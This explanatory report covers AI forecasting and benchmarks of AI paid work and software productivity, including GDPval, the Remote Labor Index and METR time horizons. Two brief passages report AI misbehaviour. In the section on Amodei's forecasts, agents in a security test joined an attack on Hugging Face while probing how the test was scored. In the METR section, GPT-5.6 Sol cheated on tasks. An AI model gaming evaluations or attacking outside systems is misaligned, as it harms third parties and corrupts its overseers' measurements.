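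- Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a former award for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous wording, such as unclear pronouns.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
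- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The question on the "first general AI system" has a harder list:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can also send images and audio.
- Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions and score at least 75% in every subject.
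- Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

Both questions also require a unified system that can explain what it is doing, so a developer can't qualify by combining a chatbot with a separate program that plays Atari.

On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the first general AI system was October 2032, from about 1,900.

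The weaker question remains open even though current language models can manage the mathematics and the ambiguous sentences. The limit on exam papers in the training data may be a bigger obstacle, since developers train models on much of the web and would struggle to show that they had left the papers out. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise a comparable test. Companies also have little commercial reason to teach their best chatbots to play a 1984 video game.

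For the harder question, the robot and the two-hour test look like the main obstacles. In October 2025, Metaculus's median forecast for passing a long adversarial Turing test was May 2029, so forecasters seem to expect something else, most likely the robot, to take longer than the conversation. The exam criterion is also stricter than it looks, because a single subject full of badly written questions could keep a system below 75%. Even if a system could do most desk work, the question could remain unresolved because the system couldn't build a model car.

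Forecasts have been unstable even for questions with exact criteria. Alexander reports that the forecast for the weaker question started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again and then fell sharply in April 2022, when Google published its PaLM results. He notes that many forecasters thought those results only confirmed what people already expected. He also cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, in which Metaculus's advantage over a simple statistical rule was smaller on the 56 AI questions than on questions in general.

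In 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected only one to five years between systems that meet these two lists and AI that beats people at everything. If they still expect that gap, such AI would arrive between about 2033 and 2037, before the researchers' date of 2042.

### A forecast of what a panel will agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel decides the question in yet another way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel's median date for general AI is 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters in the 2026 survey gave a median of 2047 under the same condition.

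The institute's 90th-percentile standard is demanding, but it is easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition in two ways. It excludes physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person. These differences should make the forecast date earlier, but it is eight years later. This may be entirely because the institute asked different people. However, the standard also requires that the system be on sale and that more than half of the panel agree that it qualifies, and either could happen years after a system first has the ability.

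Forecasts about a panel's opinion are also easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. Readers objected, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* now gives the result in the wording of the original question.

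Better wording wouldn't remove all the disagreement among experts, because they also disagree when they answer identical questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the panel's forecasts of whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

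### Amodei's two forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made forecasts for two very different thresholds. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an hour's conversation with a model could be much like one with a generally well-educated person within two or three years. He thought the most likely obstacle was a slowdown for safety reasons. He also said that models might not become existentially dangerous, take over most AI research or seriously change the economy at that point.

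The period Amodei named ended in August 2026, and his forecast looks right. Today's chatbots can discuss law, medicine or history with more knowledge than most educated people have, and people in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute tests couldn't reliably tell GPT-5 from a human. Nobody in those tests talked for an hour, and a model may still contradict itself or invent a fact where an educated person wouldn't. But Amodei's threshold was ordinary conversation, not two hours of questioning by a suspicious expert. He also said only that it "could" happen and named no judge, so it would have been hard to prove him wrong.

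That forecast was still bolder than the one most researchers were asked to make at the time. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics by 2043. Many may have expected this much sooner, but AI Impacts didn't ask about an earlier year.

Amodei later forecast when we would have what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each much faster than a person. He thought this could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In February 2025 he said it would possibly come by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

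By October 2026 it hadn't clearly arrived. Models may match leading experts on some problems in mathematics or programming, but his description covers most fields at once. The early Claude Mythos that METR tested reached 80% success only on software tasks of about three hours, far short of weeks. In the Cybernews poll, only 5.9% of researchers thought any AI system was already considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields.

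Progress toward the "country" in Amodei's "country of geniuses" has been more visible than progress toward the "geniuses". SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a security test, and around 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Large groups of agents can evidently work together and do damage without being geniuses. Amodei's forecast remains open because he gave 2026 as the earliest date and allowed for a much later one.

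The table sets these thresholds beside one another, with outcomes as of October 2026.

| Threshold | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most professions, as well as a typical person | Four groups of experts | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | Open |
| Telephone banking as well as a human | AI researchers | 2016 | 2022 | Probably too early |
| Translation as well as a fluent amateur | AI researchers | 2016 | 2023 | Probably met, at most a few years late |
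| High-school history essay | AI researchers | 2016 | 2023 | Met on time |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 | Open |
| Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | AI researchers | 2019 | 2060 | Open |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 | Open |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 | Open |
| An hour's talk like one with a well-educated person | Amodei | August 2023 | 2025–2026 | Apparently met, without a formal test |
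| "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Amodei | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | Not clearly met, still open |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 | Open |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 | Open |
| Panel agrees that general AI exists | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Open |
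| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | 2028 | Open |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | July 2026 | 2032 | Open |

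## Two tests of paid work that gave different answers

AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In autumn 2025, two teams instead measured how much paid work models could already do, and got very different results. *GDPval*, a study by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), reported that the best model's work was at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *Remote Labor Index*, a study by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reported that the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

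Both teams tested GPT-5, which scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Index. The gap is therefore not due to the tests having different leading systems.

### GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. OpenAI chose occupations that had high total wages and in which one of its models classified at least 60% of the tasks as digital. They include lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers.

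Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the finished product the professional made. The scores come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

An industrial engineer who worked on the project described redesign tasks, in which the request supplies specific design components and detailed drawings with precise measurements. The engineer has to consider visibility and how far people will walk, since shorter distances raise productivity.

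Graders from the same occupation as the task read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model tried each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. A model's win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated its work at least as good as the human professional's work. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

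Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score and did especially well on layout and appearance. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but it lost many comparisons because of bad formatting. Over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its files as images removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, so some of its failures had little to do with professional knowledge.

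Many of the losses were also mild. Other experts reviewed GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's and rated it acceptable but weaker in roughly 48% of ratings. They rated it bad or worse in 29%, including about 3% in which using it would have been catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, they preferred GPT-5's work.

Even so, a score of 39% saves an employer less than one might expect. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do one of the public tasks. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, but a professional needed 109 minutes to check the result. If the professional then redoes the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 falls short, the average time per task is

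4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, which scored 12.5%, the same procedure takes longer than working without AI. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the professional starts again from nothing after every failure. It is optimistic in leaving out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the check misses.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues mostly bought existing work. They paid 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, an average of $41 for each sample of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. After screening, they had 240 projects, for which professionals had charged a total of $143,991. The median time to complete a project was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because of a few very large projects.

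In one of them, a client wants to refurbish a flat. The agent receives a scanned floor plan in metric units, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. It has to produce:

- three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three realistic images, samples of the finishes and the 3D model behind the images
- six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches
- plans of the lighting, electrical points, floor finishes and toilet installation for the chosen layout
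- a clean, scaled version of the original floor plan in a format that architects' software can open.

For each project, three graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects. Most of the six were cheap, and together they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value of all the projects. Across all the agents, graders found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents' few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, advertisements, logos,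 written reports and interactive charts.

### Why the scores differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240 |
| Origin | Written by professionals from their work | Mostly finished freelance jobs |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Common output | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Video, 3D models, drawings, audio |
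| Graders know which work is the AI's | No, though they can sometimes guess | Yes |
| Scoring | Average of individual judgements | Majority of three |
| GPT-5's score | About 39% | 1.7% |

Projects in the Index take people more than twice as long as GDPval's public tasks. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a mid-2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents' success in the Index doesn't fall with length. Agents need only minutes for some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. For this reason, the Center doesn't summarise the results as a time horizon. Length alone therefore probably explains little of the gap between GDPval and the Index.

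Differences in context may explain part of the gap, though nobody has measured how much. GDPval's prompts often include instructions on where to find the data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When OpenAI cut this guidance, which shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. Mazeika and colleagues removed projects with insufficient briefs from the Index, but the brief for the apartment project describes only what the client wants and leaves the method to the freelancer.

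Differences in files and software seem to be the main reason the two tests gave different answers. A model can write a report or a spreadsheet largely by producing text and code. To design a bathroom, it has to build a 3D object, look at it from several sides, notice what is wrong and fix it, usually in software made for people using a mouse. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed because they couldn't check this kind of work. Even in GDPval, GPT-5 looked at its finished files as images in only 15% of cases until a new prompt told it to.

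The choice of projects makes this difference larger. Mazeika and colleagues left out Upwork's writing categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. That is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the score. If writing projects had made up a fifth of the test and the best agent had passed half of them, its automation rate would have been 12% instead of 2.5%.

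The two tests' standards for success are closer than they seem, since both require work at least as good as the professional's. If GDPval had required only acceptable work, GPT-5's score would have risen to roughly 80%, widening the gap between the tests, because experts found most of its losing work usable.

How the graders' judgements are combined matters a little. Two GDPval graders agree on a piece of work 71% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Such disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. For example, if a model's report is weaker but one grader in five prefers it, its GDPval score would average 20%, while a majority of three graders would prefer it only about 10% of the time. But this can't explain most of the gap, because if every grader had a 39% chance of favouring GPT-5 on every task, a majority of three would still favour it on 34% of them.

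Graders of the Index may also be stricter because they know which work is the AI's and are trained with a list of typical AI faults, but their instructions tell them to forgive flaws that the freelancer's work shares. Two members of the team regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that graders had wrongly failed. With only 50 checks, graders could still have wrongly failed up to 5.8% of projects, in which case the best agent's true rate could have been about 8%.

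Mazeika and colleagues also report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of reliable grading because almost every project failed, and two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The team also checked every project that graders had passed, which is a better safeguard.

Both tests were right about GPT-5 in 2025. It could often produce an office document that an experienced professional would accept, but it could hardly ever complete a design or video project. A forecaster who had seen only GDPval would have greatly overestimated it as a freelancer, and one who had seen only the Index would have underestimated its use to a lawyer or an analyst. The benchmark gap therefore exists even between two tests of paid work, so a forecaster can't assume that a high score on one kind of work will soon be followed by a high score on another.

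### Results since 2025

The best score on the Index has risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Claude Fable 5's first published score as 16.1%, roughly double the previous record. That score covers only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before it could attempt the rest. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, still well above any other model's.

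The Center for AI Safety and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page both now give the figure as 15.8%, so Fable 5 still fails about five projects in six. The leaderboard lists no newer model. The Center published Fable 5's attempts at a ring, an animated advertisement and the flat, and wouldn't accept any of them as finished work. The ring looked much better than earlier models' versions, but up close the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

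OpenAI's models gained about 1.8 percentage points a month on GDPval, at a roughly steady pace, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. At that pace, an OpenAI model would have passed 50% by about February 2026.

Scores for newer models often come from a different test with a similar name, so a headline about a "GDPval score" could refer to either test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, adapted OpenAI's tasks into a benchmark called GDPval-AA. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, a chess system in which players gain points when they beat one another and lose points when they lose. In its second version, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means graders would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. These ratings can't be converted into OpenAI's win-or-tie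 rate, which compares models with professionals.

The drop is surprising because Astra beats Sol on most other tests. Astra may have scored lower because it does less work on each task. It took an average of 24 turns (rounds of output and tool use), compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models. If so, the lower rating reflects how Astra approaches long tasks more than what it can do.

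A small test by Epoch AI suggests that even the newest models can't yet take over a desk job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could not yet automate Epoch. Eleven tasks from one employer are too few to estimate how often AI can do such work, but the people judging the results knew what the work was for.

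### When software grades the work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so both teams tried to automate it. OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. It agreed with people less often when it judged work by OpenAI's own stronger models, a bias consistent with earlier research showing that language models tend to favour their own answers. The grader also had no internet access and could run only one programming language, so OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks.

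The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate grader for the Index, an agent that opens both pieces of work in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%. It then tried the grader on two models that hadn't been part of this adjustment:

| Model | Human graders | Automated grader |
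|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated grader overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 more than twofold. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between two versions of an agent. But it would badly mislead a forecaster who needs the actual rate. It had already scored agents above 18% before Fable 5, which human graders scored at 15.8%.

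GPT-5.5's attempt at the flat helps explain the error. It delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator. The picture was supposed to come from the 3D model, which was a crude, misshapen block. A grader can notice this only by opening the 3D file and looking around, and today's agents are bad at operating such software. The automated grader therefore misses the same faults the agent missed when it did the work.

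A change in how the newer agents worked may have made this worse. A second AI agent now reviews each piece of work and sends it back for revision until it approves the work or the money runs out. This improves the results, but it also selects for work that looks right to an AI reviewer, and an AI grader is likely to miss similar errors. The Center hasn't tested this explanation.

### How long until 50%?

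The best score on the Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. One could extrapolate from this rise to estimate when the score would reach 50%.

The simplest method is to extend a straight line. A gain of 13.3 points in eight months is about 1.66 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 34.2 points would take about 20.6 months, so agents would reach 50% in early 2028.

The other method extrapolates the odds of success. A score of 2.5% means 1 success for every 39 failures, and 15.8% means 1 for every 5.3, so the odds rose about 7.3-fold in eight months, or 28% a month. To reach 50%, which is 1 success for every failure, the odds have to rise another 5.3-fold. At 28% a month, this would take about 6.7 months, until early 2027. This path is a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of the odds and an S-curve, steepest at 50%, on a graph of the score.

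(With the first published score of 16.1%, the answers are 19.9 and 6.6 months.)

A forecaster can't tell from two points which method is right, because the straight line and the S-curve both pass exactly through them. Choosing between them requires more points or a reason to expect one shape. The long run gives some reason to prefer the S-curve, since a straight line would pass 100% in a little over four years. But the rise still might not follow an S-curve over the next year, and it could level off at 60% rather than 100%.

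An intermediate result gives only limited help in choosing between the straight line and the odds method. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about halfway between the two dates, scored 4.2%. The straight line gives about 9% for that month and the odds method about 6.5%. The score is closer to the odds method's estimate but below both, and the sudden rise afterwards came just when the Center changed how it ran the agents.

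The later agents had more time, bigger budgets and better tools. In the first round, one common set-up stopped an agent after an hour by default, and no agent could spend more than $30 on a project, though the average cost was $2.34. For the three newest models, the Center allowed up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also supplied a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and added the AI reviewer. These changes make the newer scores a better measure of what models can do. But the update has no score for an older model under the new conditions, so we can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from better models.

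This weakens both extrapolations. If the new set-up accounts for half of the gain, the models themselves improved more slowly than either extrapolation implies, and the Center can't introduce the same set-up again. Further changes could still bring further gains. Newer models are also getting better at operating a computer, the skill that holds agents back most. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes about half the time.

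The starting score of 2.5% is also uncertain because it represents only six projects. Two more successes would raise the odds estimate to 7.9 months, and two fewer would lower it to 5.6. The eight-month period is debatable too. It starts when Mazeika and colleagues published the Index, but Manus had produced most of its work in June 2025, about a year before Fable 5's result. If the rise took twelve months, the straight-line estimate would be 31 more months and the odds estimate 10. These estimates suggest that agents could pass 50% at almost any time from early 2027 to the end of 2028, or later if progress stalls.

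### What a rate of 50% would mean

An automation rate of 50% on the Index wouldn't mean that AI had automated half of all remote work, because the Index leaves out some kinds of projects. It excludes those that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds, as with search-engine marketing. Ordinary jobs often have these features, which can make the work much harder for AI, as they do in customer service. The Index also excludes writing projects, and including them would raise the rate. The rate for all freelance work might therefore be higher or lower than the Index's rate.

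The rate also counts a $50 logo the same as a $20,000 animation. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. If agents keep succeeding mainly at cheap projects, they could pass half of all projects while people still did most of the work by value.

A client who receives ten pieces of work, five of them unusable, also has to check all ten to find the good ones. Checking a 3D model or a set of building plans may take someone with the skills to do the job. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project and half of them passed, each success would cost $300 before any checking, more than the median freelancer's price of $200. Its average spending may be well below the limit, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall, but an agent can pass on the Index without being cheaper than a person.

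Even cheap and reliable agents would take time to spread, and clients may respond by ordering different work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. The Index uses a fixed set of 240 projects, so it can't measure work that clients start ordering only once AI is available.

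## Software development as a test of whether skill becomes output

Software development is the best occupation for checking whether higher test scores lead to more finished work. Programmers adopted AI earlier than people in most other professions, and many keep their code on GitHub, a site that records every change. Researchers can therefore measure AI's effect on test tasks, on real tasks, on the amount of code developers produce and on the apps people use. So far, the gains get smaller from the first of these measures to the last.

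### How METR computes a time horizon

METR is a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work without human help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They calculated it in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, that a computer can score. The easiest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
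2. Professionals with about five years' experience did most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of the tasks that had no timings.
3. Each AI agent tried every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.

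The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, p is one half. If a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, it has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. One of the paper's main authors corrected this misreading in a January 2026 note for METR.

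A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results were in line with task lengths based on the contractors' times. On that evidence, a one-hour horizon might correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work.

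### From four minutes to twelve hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, and the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The value for Opus 4.6, the longest horizon METR had measured at that point, includes the correction.

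According to the January figures, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend on which tasks are used. With the older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress look faster.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon would have to double 3.8 more times to get there, which would happen in early 2028, mid-2027 or early 2027 under the three doubling times. If the 12-hour estimate is twice the true value, each date moves back by only one doubling time, so the choice of which trend to extend matters more.

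Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. On the older tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which *tdko's Shortform* cites as evidence against a forecast of ever-faster growth. For Opus 4.6 the drop is about tenfold, from 12 hours to a little over one. An employer who wants work to be right four times in five can therefore delegate far less than the 50% horizon suggests. One who needs 99% can delegate less still, though METR has too few tasks to measure how much less.

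The estimates for the best models are fragile. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A March 2026 METR analysis found that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and move its 50% point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published would cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. *How to Game the METR Plot* criticizes the 2025 estimates on similar grounds, since only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons that year.

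When METR added the early Claude Mythos to its time-horizon measurements, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, so although time horizons have clearly grown fast, there is no reliable figure for the newest models.

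### The 2025 trial

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do about half of METR's one-hour tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models of that generation saved time on real work. The study recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. Each developer worked on a large, established project they already knew. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their projects, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

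The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for that task. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

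The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Outside experts predicted larger savings, averaging 39% among 34 economics specialists and 38% among 54 machine learning specialists. Over 246 tasks, AI instead made the work take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. That mistake is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, including those behind some of the AI laboratories' own figures on automated research.

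Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers overrated AI and so used it too readily. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors share. This evidence is suggestive at best, because 16 developers are too few to compare subgroups reliably.

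The slowdown may be consistent with the time horizon. If outsiders would need 5 to 18 times as long as these developers, as they did on METR's own code, then the two-hour tasks would count as 10 to 36 hours long on METR's scale, far beyond a model with a one-hour horizon. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the main function of such a task right but leave out documentation and tests. That work would pass an automatic check of the main function, but the project's maintainers wouldn't accept it.

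The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools in use from February to June 2025, among developers who knew their code unusually well. It is very weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, and Becker and colleagues thought better models might soon speed up the same developers.

### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones did over 800 tasks. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

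The bigger problem was who took part and what they worked on. The trial required people to do about half their tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused to take part. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and two with AI.

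For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time for three of them by 90% but makes no difference to the other seven. AI would save 27% of the total time, but if the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving would be zero.

Other problems made the data less reliable. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while they waited, struggled to say how long a task had taken.

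METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. That is still only half of what the experts had predicted for the first trial, although nobody can check the assumptions against the developers who stayed away.

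### A company that doubled its output

Trials like METR's are getting harder to run because fewer developers agree to work without AI. The alternative is to study records of what developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that have been added to the main version of a project's code.

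The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The share of pull requests merged fell only slightly.

Some of the rise might have happened anyway. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer began using the tools and kept rising as they used them more. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that builds up over time. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, particularly since developers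 chose when and how heavily to use AI.

He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the opposite of what would happen if developers were making them smaller because their boss was counting them. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But nobody measured what the added code was worth, and the company's monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

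The results conflict with METR's 2025 trial less than they first appear to. AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only about 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. That trial, METR's first, used old, large projects, earlier models and developers who were mostly new to Cursor. The company that He and colleagues studied also had favorable conditions, including an unlimited budget for AI tools, so they treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

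### From code to finished software

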